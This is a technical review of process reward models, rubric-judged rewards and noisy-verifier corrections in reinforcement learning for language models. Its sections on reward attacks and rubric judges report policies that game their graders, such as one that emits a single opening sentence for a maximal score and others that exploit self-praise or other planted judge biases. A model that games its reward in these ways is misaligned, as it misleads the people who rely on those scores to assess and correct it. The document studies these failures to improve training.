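### How process reward models learn to score steps

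A process reward model learns from solutions in which each step has a label, right or wrong. Human labels are slow and expensive, so developers often estimate them by sampling. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe how Alibaba's Qwen team did this:

1. They collected about 500,000 problems with known answers, and Qwen models wrote six to eight solutions to each.
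2. They split each solution into steps. From each step, a model wrote eight continuations that ended in a final answer.
3. They labeled a step correct if at least one of the eight continuations reached the known answer. In another version, the label was the share that did.
4. They discarded everything after the first step labeled wrong and trained a language model to predict the remaining labels.

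Labels based on a model's continuations from a step show whether the model can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is right. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong step counts as correct if a continuation repairs the mistake, and a correct step counts as wrong if every continuation fails later.

Suppose a model recovers from a certain mistake in 10% of its continuations. With eight continuations, there is a 57% chance that at least one succeeds, so the wrong step is usually labeled correct. A correct step on a hard problem has the same 57% chance if the model also succeeds from it 10% of the time. With 16 continuations, both chances rise to 81%, so more sampling doesn't separate the two steps. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that steps labeled correct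 because of very few successes act like reversed labels and harm training.

Xie and colleagues compared sampled labels with human labels from PRM800K, a collection of step-by-step solutions. Across seven Qwen models, the two sets of labels agreed on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. Agreement rose to between 66.7% and 71.0% when a judge discounted continuations that succeeded only by revising the step being labeled. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from errors in the human labels, since Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong.

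Zhang and colleagues tested how the source of the labels affects the grader. The table shows how well each grader found the first wrong step in a solution, on a 100-point scale, and how often it picked a correct answer from eight finished solutions.

| Source of labels | Solutions used in training | Finding the first wrong step | Picking from eight solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
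| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The grader trained on sampled labels was the worst of the three at finding mistakes but slightly better than the other two at picking answers. This makes sense because sampled labels measure the chance of reaching the right answer. A developer who tested graders only on picking answers could choose the one that is worst at finding mistakes. None of the three graders beat a majority vote among the eight solutions, which scored 66.2%.

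The team then kept only solutions where sampling and the judge placed the first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the data, but a grader trained on it found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

### When step scores become the reward

Developers usually combine step scores into a single reward by taking the last score, the lowest score or the product of all of them. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2024 AIME problems using only this kind of reward.

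One run used Skywork-1.5B, a process reward model that estimates the chance of success at each step, and took the final step's score as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out how much of the gain came from style, the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain.

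The other 57% may come from features that rephrasing doesn't remove, such as more elaborate solutions. It isn't evidence of better mathematics, since almost all the answers were still wrong. Rephrasing ordinary solutions changed the scores of a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average, which suggests that the policy had learned wording that the grader scored highly.

The other run used a Qwen process reward model trained to find the first error, with the lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 steps the reward reached its maximum and accuracy fell to zero. The policy was writing only one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mathematical error, so even a perfect error detector could give it the maximum score. The scoring standard was flawed because it rewarded the absence of mistakes without requiring an answer. Skywork's model differed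 in that its scores were wrong by its own standard, since it predicted success for solutions that almost always failed.

The Qwen grader had seemed safer than Skywork-1.5B in a separate test, in which Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. They raised Skywork-1.5B's average score from 0.24 to 0.95 but could not raise the Qwen model's. A grader's resistance to this attack therefore did not predict its resistance in training.

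These runs don't show how much accuracy a policy loses, because the policy could solve almost no AIME problems to begin with. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) used easier problems and compared several rewards in separate training runs of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Product of step scores only | 31.2% | 14.2% |
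| Answer check, or product of step scores if every rollout fails | 71.0% | 39.6% |
| Separate advantage for each step, no answer check | 67.7% | 34.0% |
| Answer check, or separate step advantages if every rollout fails (VeriGate) | 72.1% | 41.6% |

The policy trained on the product of step scores did far worse than the one trained on the answer check. VeriGate avoids this by using the process reward model only when the answer check rejects every rollout in a group. If the check accepts some rollouts and rejects others, it alone determines the reward, so the policy can't gain by replacing a right answer with a wrong solution that the process reward model scores higher.

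The size of the loss depended on both the policy and the grader. A 7-billion-parameter policy scored 92.0% on GSM8K when trained with the product of step scores and 92.3% with the answer check. When the step scores came from Math-Shepherd, a weaker process reward model, MATH-500 accuracy was 36.2%, compared with 14.2% for the stronger grader in the table. Training with the more accurate grader gave the worse result, as it did with the fine-tuned verifier in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

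VeriGate also changes how the step scores enter the update. For step j of rollout i, it adds the score r of that step to the scores of all later steps, up to the last step S. It then compares the sum with the sums for all the steps in the group:

c(i, j) = r(i, j) + r(i, j + 1) + … + r(i, S)

advantage of step j = (c(i, j) − mean of all c) / (standard deviation of all c)

Early and late steps of a solution can therefore get different advantages. A grader bias that raises all the sums in a group by the same amount cancels out, but a bias toward longer solutions doesn't. If every step scores 0.5, the first step has a sum of 2 in a four-step solution and 4 in an eight-step one, so the longer solution gets larger advantages even though none of its steps is better.

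Even without the answer check, this method scored 67.7% on GSM8K, so much of the damage seems to come from multiplying the step scores into one number. Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate improves on the answer check by about 20% on average, but that figure averages relative gains. The average gain over six benchmarks is 3.0 percentage points, most of it from AMC.

The process reward model still has considerable influence under VeriGate, because it determines the update when the answer checker rejects every attempt at a problem. At the start of training, the small policy failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems. The process reward model also determines the update when the checker wrongly rejects every correct answer to a problem.

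### How a rubric becomes a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the judge a question, a response and all the criteria for that question. The judge explains its verdict on each criterion and then marks it as met or not met. The instructions tell it to accept a criterion with several parts only if the response satisfies all of them, though it need not cover every item in a list of examples. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for undesirable features:

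reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

The formula uses the absolute value of each weight. Suppose a rubric about a baby's fever gives 5 points for explaining when to see a doctor, 3 for explaining how to take a temperature, and −2 for recommending aspirin. A response that explains when to see a doctor but not how to take a temperature, and doesn't recommend aspirin, earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

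If the judge also credits temperature instructions that aren't there, the reward rises to 1.0. If the other seven responses in the group earn 0.7, this one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single accepted answer would get under pass-or-fail grading. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a wrong credit worth 1 point would have the same effect. Small judging errors can therefore produce large updates when the responses are otherwise equally good.

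### Judges that misapply the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. Rewards came from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models evaluated the results but gave no rewards. On medical responses the model wrote before this training, the weak judge disagreed with the panel's majority on 17.1% of criteria and the strong judge on 7.9%.

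Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the last check. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise with the weak judge in medicine.

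As real improvements run out, errors will make up more of the new credits even if the judge makes them at random, so a rising share of wrong credits doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting the judge. But the weak judge's reward kept rising after the panel's score had leveled off, which suggests that the errors were systematic. The pattern was similar on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. The policy's score with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7%, compared with a final score of 31.6% with the strong judge.

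Across all four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 wrong credits. In 36%, the response met only part of a criterion, and in 35%, the judge credited something the response had left unstated. The remaining 29% went mostly to responses that were on the right topic but did not make the required claim. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls credit for missing content "vacuous credit". The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

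The panel also makes mistakes. Its members scored 79.7 to 80.9 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with medical experts that weights passes and fails equally. The strong judge scored 80.2, about the same as the panel's members, and the weak judge scored 76.3. Some of the credits that the panel called wrong may therefore have been right.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) notes that using several judges doesn't remove the biases they share. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained policies with judges that reason before deciding. The policies learned to produce responses that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation.

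### How long a policy takes to find a bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge to measure how soon a policy would exploit them. They trained Qwen3-4B on the judge's rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 for responses with one feature, such as self-praise. They marked the start of exploitation as the training step where the bonus had clearly inflated the reward and the feature had become common in high-scoring responses.

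| Feature that earned a bonus | Start of exploitation, instruction-following task | Start of exploitation, medical task |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Blessing phrases | Not exploited | Step 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| A certain format | Step 301 | Not exploited |

The policy generally exploited a feature sooner if, early in training, responses with that feature also tended to be good. This fits the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which a trigger could spread along with correct reasoning. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two unexploited features were too rare in the policy's responses, and that longer training might have changed the result. The evidence for the pattern is six start times, some of them uncertain. For the format bias, the estimated start ranges from step 301 to step 443, depending on the threshold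 used.

A bias that the policy takes longer to find can still do more damage. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and the model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. The policy that exploited blessing phrases from step 68 scored 43.2, while the one that exploited self-praise from step 460 scored 36.1. Self-praise also did the most damage on the instruction-following task. A developer who tested this judge for only 400 steps would have missed the self-praise bias.

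### Rubrics that ask for the wrong thing

A better judge would remove the planted biases and many of the wrongly awarded credits, but the strong judge did not solve every problem in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. A panel of three models preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

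On a seven-point scale, the panel rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Its responses had become nearly three times as long.

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding something undesirable. A response that failed all of the latter criteria would lose 8.6 points out of 100, which it could recover by meeting more inclusion criteria, worth about a tenth of their total weight. A judge that applied the rubric perfectly would give the same score.

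The comparison between judges supports this separation. Ratings of overall quality, made without a rubric, fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science under the weak judge, but by 0.95 and 0.31 under the strong judge. The strong judge prevented much of the decline, and the faulty rubrics may explain the rest.

The preference for the untrained model may be somewhat exaggerated. Under the instructions for judging without a rubric, a long response with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate one. This standard is reasonable, but it works against the trained policy's style. Each combination of judge and subject also had only one training run.

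In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the same judge scored the same medical responses against two sets of criteria. Training raised scores on the criteria about coverage but lowered them on the physicians' criteria, so the difference must come from the criteria. Judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained model, one in about two thirds of comparisons and another in nearly all. One trained policy's answer to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

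Checking a policy against another rubric may not reveal the problem. The medical policy trained with the strong judge improved on HealthBench, but 76.1% of HealthBench's weight also rewards responses for what they include. When the panel rated responses to HealthBench questions without a rubric, it scored the trained policy lower overall than the untrained model (4.41 versus 4.64 out of 7).

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write responses, and measure how much less likely those responses become when the rubric is hidden. A shrinking difference means the policy has learned to write as if it could see the rubric. This measure closely followed the panel's rubric score and showed when training with the weak judge had stopped helping. But under the strong judge, the measure kept improving even though the panel, judging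 without the rubric, preferred the untrained model. The check measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't detect a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

Some rubric faults do much more damage than others. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which incomplete rubrics lowered scores gradually, while reversed criteria cut them from 23.4 to 2.9. They also report that policies scored 32.0 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written without a reference answer, and 35.9 when the rubrics were written with one.

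## Correcting the update for known error rates

If a verifier's errors are random and a developer knows how often they occur, the developer can adjust the reward values so that, on average, correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, as they would under a perfect verifier. The developer still can't tell which verdicts are wrong. How much the adjustment helps the policy is less clear, because subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the spread cancels most of the change.

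### From noisy labels to noisy rewards

The method comes from classification. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan et al., 2013) showed how to transform a loss, the quantity that training minimizes, so that its average over noisy labels equals the original loss on clean ones. This requires knowing the probability of each kind of labeling error. Patrini et al. (2017) distinguished backward correction, which applies the inverse of the error process to the loss, from forward correction, which applies the error process to the model's predictions before comparing them with the noisy labels.

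In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018), Wang, Liu and Li brought the idea to reinforcement learning. They described the errors with a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of observing each reward given the true one. They used it to calculate surrogate rewards, replacement values whose averages match the true rewards. This method requires sorting continuous rewards into bins, and finer bins require estimating a larger matrix. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) generalizes the matrix so that the observed rewards can stay continuous.

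RLVR needs only a two-by-two matrix because its rewards are usually 0 or 1. Correcting the labels themselves would be much harder. Yang and colleagues point out that a reasoning problem has no fixed list of possible answers, so nobody could tabulate how often one answer replaces another.

### Backward correction

With random errors, the expected reward is the false-positive rate plus J times the true reward. Solving for the true reward gives the backward correction:

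corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) / J

Take the earlier verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so that J is 0.7. An accepted rollout now scores (1 − 0.2) / 0.7, or 1.143, and a rejected one scores (0 − 0.2) / 0.7, or −0.286. The averages come out as intended:

correct answers: 0.9 × 1.143 + 0.1 × (−0.286) = 1

wrong answers: 0.2 × 1.143 + 0.8 × (−0.286) = 0

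Individual rewards are still wrong as often as before the correction, and the errors become larger as J shrinks. The variance of the corrected reward is e(1 − e)/J², where e is the false-negative rate for correct answers and the false-positive rate for wrong ones.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Accepted rollout | Rejected rollout | Standard deviation for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
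| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | +1.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.3 | +2.33 | −1.00 | 1.63 |
| 40% | 50% | 0.1 | +6.00 | −4.00 | 5.00 |

Estimating a correct answer's reward with the same precision takes about 136 times as many rollouts at a J of 0.1 as at 0.7. But the correction does not make the verifier less informative, because dividing by J magnifies the random errors and the difference between correct and wrong answers by the same factor.

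### Forward correction

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive both corrections for RLVR. Their forward correction reweights the rollouts so that the average update points the same way as it would with a perfect verifier, and it needs only the false-negative rate. The following weights have that property, with n as the false-negative rate and f as the false-positive rate:

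accepted rollout: n

rejected rollout: n − 1

The average weights are then:

correct answers: (1 − n) × n + n × (n − 1) = 0

wrong answers: f × n + (1 − f) × (n − 1) = −(1 − f − n) = −J

On average, the update makes wrong answers less likely and has no direct effect on correct ones. Correct answers still become more likely, because probabilities add up to 1. The average update is J times the clean one, and the developer doesn't need to know f.

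The table compares the two corrections with the raw reward for the verifier with error rates of 20% and 10%.

| Method | Accepted rollout | Rejected rollout | Average for correct answers | Average for wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Backward | 1.143 | −0.286 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Forward | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.7 |

The forward correction never divides by J, so its weights stay between −1 and 1 however bad the verifier is. Consistent with this, Cai and colleagues report that the forward correction converged faster than the backward one and remained stable under heavier noise.

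The forward weights equal the raw rewards minus 0.9, and the false-negative rate only determines that constant. Subtracting a constant from every reward does not change a policy gradient method's average update, so the raw rewards already give J times the clean update.

That constant can still matter in a finite sample. If training uses the weights without subtracting a group average, a group of eight rejected rollouts produces an update that lowers the probability of all eight, whereas GRPO would make no update. The relative size of the weights also depends on the verifier's false-negative rate. At 10%, the weights are +0.1 for acceptances and −0.9 for rejections, so the policy learns mainly from rejections. At 80%, they are +0.8 and −0.2, so it learns mainly from acceptances, which is appropriate when the verifier rejects most correct answers.

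### What group averages cancel

Suppose the verifier accepts three of eight rollouts and the developer applies the backward correction before GRPO calculates the advantages. The rewards become 1.143 and −0.286 instead of 1 and 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.692, so each accepted rollout gets an advantage of (1.143 − 0.25) / 0.692, or +1.29, the same as without the correction. The correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO cancels both changes when it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation.

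According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues avoid the cancellation by applying their corrections after the normalization. El Mansouri and colleagues instead replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would have been under a perfect verifier. They take the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part that the verifier's errors contribute:

Z = variance of corrected rewards − [m × n × (1 − n) + (1 − m) × f × (1 − f)] / J²

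Here m is the group's average corrected reward, which estimates the policy's accuracy. Dividing by √Z instead of the usual standard deviation gives these advantages for the same verifier and a group of eight:

| Rollouts accepted | Standard GRPO, accepted and rejected | With √Z, accepted and rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.29 and −0.77 | +1.77 and −1.06 |
| 2 | +1.73 and −0.58 | +3.08 and −1.03 |
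| 1 | +2.65 and −0.38 | Z is negative |

This correction increases the advantages most when few rollouts are accepted, which restores some of the extra weight that a perfect verifier would give to hard questions. But the estimate is unreliable in small groups. If the verifier accepts only one rollout in eight, that is fewer than its false positives alone would usually produce, and the estimated variance is negative. El Mansouri and colleagues then replace the variance with a small positive number, and a smaller number produces a larger advantage.

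Most of their experiments use Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, so the correction's division by J still changes the advantages. Since they use one pair of error rates for the whole dataset, the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, which is 1.43 when J is 0.7. Without a KL penalty, this is equivalent to raising the learning rate by 43%, which would have little effect with an optimizer like Adam that rescales its steps.

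A KL penalty gives the correction something to do, because it strengthens the rewards relative to the penalty. For Dr. GRPO with a penalty of strength β, the idealized analysis by El Mansouri and colleagues gives:

log-odds of a correct answer after training = log-odds under the reference model + J / β

Suppose the reference model is right half the time and the penalty is set so that a perfect verifier would bring the policy to 90%. With a J of 0.7, the policy levels off at 82%. Dividing the rewards by 0.7 restores the 90%, but so does reducing the penalty to 70% of its original value. If the developer also divides the learning rate by 0.7, every update is identical to the one made with the corrected rewards. A developer who knows the error rates can calculate how far to change these two settings, but ordinary tuning could arrive at the same values.

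### Estimating the error rates

A developer can estimate both rates by running the verifier on answers known to be right or wrong. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the GSM8K training problems, about 1,494 examples, and changed numbers in half of the correct solutions to make them wrong. They then counted how often each reward model accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one.

Estimating J takes many more examples when J is small. To estimate J to within 10% of its value with 95% confidence, their bound requires about 1,800 examples of each kind when J is 0.7 and about 88,000 when it is 0.1. The bound is conservative. For a reward model with a J of 0.46, it gives a margin of error of 0.108 with their sample, while the usual formula for proportions gives about 0.045.

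The error rates were estimated on correct solutions from the dataset and wrong ones made by deliberate edits. Neither resembles what the policy writes, and a larger sample of the same kind would not fix that. The rates are also set before training, although a verifier's errors can change as the policy improves. With Dr. GRPO, a bad estimate does limited harm because it only makes the multiplier too large or too small.

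Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by using a small language model to recheck a sample of the answers that the rule-based checker rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, the sample is about 10% of the rejected answers. If the checker accepts 300 of 1,000 rollouts, all correctly, and the small model overturns 7 of 70 rechecked rejections, then about 70 of all 700 rejections are false negatives. The checker has therefore rejected about 70 of 370 correct answers, a false-negative rate of 19%.

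Using a small model to recheck rejected answers gives an unreliable estimate of the false-negative rate when the policy fails most problems. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rollouts are correct and the checker accepts only those, so the true false-negative rate is zero. If the small model wrongly overturns 5% of the 980 rejections, it adds 49 apparent false negatives, and the estimated rate becomes 49 out of 69, or 71%. The rechecking model therefore needs a very low false-positive rate on hard questions.

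### Results with planted errors

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped rewards at known rates and used those rates in the correction. The table shows final accuracy on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO. Without noise, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% and Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.7%.

| False-positive and false-negative rates | J | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
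| 5% and 15% | 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 10% and 20% | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 20% and 30% | 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 30% and 40% | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 40% and 50% | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The correction also helped three larger models, with up to 4 billion parameters, trained on MATH at two noise levels each. The gains in these six cases ranged from 0.5 to 6.7 points. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce gains in all 16 comparisons, so the direction of the effect is credible.

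The cause of the improvement is less certain. At the three lowest noise levels, the corrected Llama runs beat the noise-free run by 2.8 to 5.4 points. A correction that only removes bias could at best match noise-free training, and would usually do slightly worse because the random errors remain. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, improving performance on new problems. A simpler possibility is that the noise-free run had too low a learning rate or too strong a KL penalty, and the correction happened to compensate.

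The uncorrected runs may also have been unusually vulnerable. Their losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points, far more than in most experiments with random flips. Gupta and Joshi note that the set-up had no ratio clipping and that restoring it in a short test raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points. The correction still helped with clipping on, but some of the reported gain probably makes up for the missing clipping.

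Cai and colleagues tested a harder case, in which false negatives depended on the format of the answer. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. These false negatives are systematic, so the theory of random noise does not explain the gain. A high estimated false-negative rate may help by making rejections count for less, which pushes the policy less strongly away from correct answers in the wrong format. Uncorrected noise also harmed other skills. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, dropped from 73.9 to 43.9.

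### Results with real verifiers

The gains are smaller when the errors come from real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi put the improvement in the study by Cai and colleagues at 1.2 to 2.8 points over rule-based rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues used two reward models for GSM8K and one for APPS, a collection of programming problems, again with Dr. GRPO:

| Policy | Reward model | Estimated J | Uncorrected | Corrected |
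|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B, for code | 0.24 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B, for code | 0.24 | 8.6% | 8.7% |

AceMath had a higher estimated J than the other mathematics reward model, but both policies performed worse when trained with it. Either its errors in training differed from its errors on the edited solutions, or they were not random. The correction still helped, as expected if it works mainly by strengthening the rewards relative to the KL penalty.

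An experiment with standard GRPO suggests how much these scores vary by chance. El Mansouri and colleagues trained Qwen with the backward correction alone, without √Z. They argue that standardization cancels this correction, so accuracy should match that of the uncorrected runs. Instead, it was 72.8% with one reward model, compared with 76.5% uncorrected, and 73.1% with the other, compared with 72.4%. A gap of 3.7 points between equivalent updates more likely reflects chance or a detail of the implementation, though they take the lower score as evidence that the method needs √Z. The full correction's gains over the uncorrected runs were smaller than this gap, at 2.7 and 2.8 points.

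Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied the backward correction outside mathematics and code, to train agents that operate desktop software by clicking and typing. A vision-language model classified each task as finished or unfinished based on the instruction and the final screenshot. The researchers estimated the model's error rates separately for macOS, Windows and Linux, using 840 held-out tasks for each.

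The experiments used PPO, which doesn't standardize rewards within groups. With corrected rewards and a separate model for each operating system, success rates rose from 8.4% to 20.3% on macOS, from 33.1% to 44.2% on Windows and from 28.3% to 43.2% on Linux. The average success rate was 5.1 percentage points higher than with raw rewards.

Sumyk and Kosovan discount the final reward by episode length, so subtracting the false-positive rate may matter in their setting. With raw rewards, a failed attempt receives the false-positive rate on average before discounting, so short failures get more reward than long ones. After the correction, failures receive zero on average whatever their length.

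None of these corrections can separate false positives from correct answers, because both receive the same reward. If a question has a negative J, multiplying its advantages by a positive number strengthens an update that is already in the wrong direction, which is why forward correction did not help with wrong answer keys. Gupta and Joshi add that nobody has tested the corrections against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

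### Clipping and entropy

Some methods try to limit the damage from noise without estimating error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues found that one of these, ratio clipping, made training more stable. But clipping applies equally to right and wrong verdicts, so it does not remove the bias.

Another approach controls the policy's entropy. A policy that becomes confident too early may settle on a wrong label, and its rollouts become so similar that few groups have mixed rewards. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Exploration to Exploitation*, therefore add an entropy term to the loss:

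total loss = GRPO loss − λ × average token entropy

Early in training, λ is positive, which encourages varied responses. After a set number of steps, it becomes negative, which encourages confident responses.

They tested the method on models that process both text and images. In the main task, Qwen2.5-VL-3B read an instruction and had to point to the right element in a screenshot. They created wrong labels by moving the target box to a random place that did not overlap the original. The table shows accuracy on 500 test examples, on which the untrained model scored 70.6%.

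| Wrong labels | GRPO | Always raise entropy | Always lower entropy | Raise, then lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.2% | 83.0% | 79.0% | 83.6% |
| 50% | 76.2% | 77.8% | 77.4% | 80.2% |
| 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% | 73.2% | 75.8% |

With half the labels wrong, the two-stage method came within two points of ordinary GRPO on clean labels. Its gain over GRPO rose from 4.0 points to 4.8 when every label was wrong. That gain can't come from making better use of correct labels, so at least part of the benefit must come from the entropy schedule itself, much as random rewards can raise scores without providing information.

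The wrong labels were probably also mild. A model that can already find most buttons will rarely point to a random box elsewhere on the screen, so most of these labels would be inactive. The method has not been shown to resist labels that match the policy's own mistakes.

On a second task, recognizing breeds of cats and dogs, the two-stage method and GRPO differed by at most 0.9 points at every noise level. According to the supplement to *From Exploration to Exploitation* (2026), the two-stage method works best when the model already has some ability at the task. Otherwise, raising entropy early can strengthen wrong responses before the policy has found a correct one.

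### Why methods from classification transfer poorly

Yang and colleagues tried several standard remedies for noisy labels in RLVR, using their set-up of 800 mathematics problems with half the labels wrong. A confidence penalty discourages the model from putting nearly all its probability on one output, much like the first stage of the entropy schedule. Label smoothing shifts some of the training target's weight away from the given label. Small-loss selection trains only on the examples the model fits most easily. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with a random selection of examples as a control.

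| Method | Active wrong labels | Inactive wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| Confidence penalty | 36.6% | 38.1% |
| Label smoothing | 35.1% | 37.9% |
| Random selection | 34.8% | 38.0% |
| Small-loss selection | 18.1% | 36.6% |

With inactive labels, the confidence penalty and label smoothing did no better than random selection, so their gains of about two points are weak evidence of robustness. With active labels, only the confidence penalty improved on plain GRPO. It gained 1.1 points in mathematics and 7.1 points on three benchmarks in other subjects.

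Small-loss selection was the clear failure, and with active labels it left the policy well below the untrained model's 24.8%. The method works in classification because a network usually learns the correctly labeled examples before it memorizes the mislabeled ones, so a low loss suggests a correct label.

Yang and colleagues explain that in RLVR, a low loss often means the rollouts are all correct or all wrong. A filter that keeps low-loss questions therefore keeps uninformative ones and discards those with both correct and wrong rollouts, which drive learning. It may also keep the most harmful labels, because when all eight rollouts repeat a wrong answer in the key, their rewards are identical and the question looks as well learned as one with a correct label.

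## Replacing suspect labels with the model's majority answer

Small-loss selection fails because a low loss doesn't show whether a label is right. The rollouts contain better evidence. If the key lists 24 but most rollouts reach 42, the key may well be wrong, and a developer could train on 42 instead. This helps when the majority answer, the one the rollouts give most often, is right more often than the key, but it does harm when most rollouts make the same mistake.

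### Training with no answer key

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models with majority answers as the only labels. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the test questions without showing it the correct answers. The model answers each question 64 times, the most common answer becomes the label, and a GRPO update uses 32 of those responses. Each time the question comes up again, a new vote sets the label.

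Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Random rewards also raise this model's MATH-500 score by more than 20 points, so part of the gain may not come from the votes. Llama-3.1-8B's improvement from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 is better evidence that the votes help, because random rewards rarely help Llama models.

These gains are surprising because most of the labels on the harder test were wrong. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, its majority answer was correct for only 37% of questions (the label accuracy). Yet 92% of the rewards matched what a perfect verifier would have given (the reward accuracy).

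### Right rewards from wrong labels

Suppose the correct answer is 42 and the policy's eight rollouts give seven different answers. Only 24 appears twice, so it becomes the label.

| Answer | Rollouts | Reward with the label 24 | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 42 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Five other wrong answers | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The label is wrong, but five of the eight rewards are right, because a wrong answer that differs from the wrong label still correctly gets a reward of zero. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Lucky hits were common on AIME 2024 because the untrained model's answers were so scattered that the most frequent one made up only 16.6% of them.

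High reward accuracy doesn't explain why training works, though. A verifier that rejected every rollout would give seven of the eight rollouts in this example the right reward, and would be right about 87% of the time for a model that solves 12.9% of problems. The policy would still learn nothing. In the example, each rollout that reached 24 gets an advantage of +1.73, while the only correct rollout, which reached 42, gets −0.58, the same as the remaining wrong ones. The update therefore makes the wrong answer 24 more likely, and J for this question is negative.

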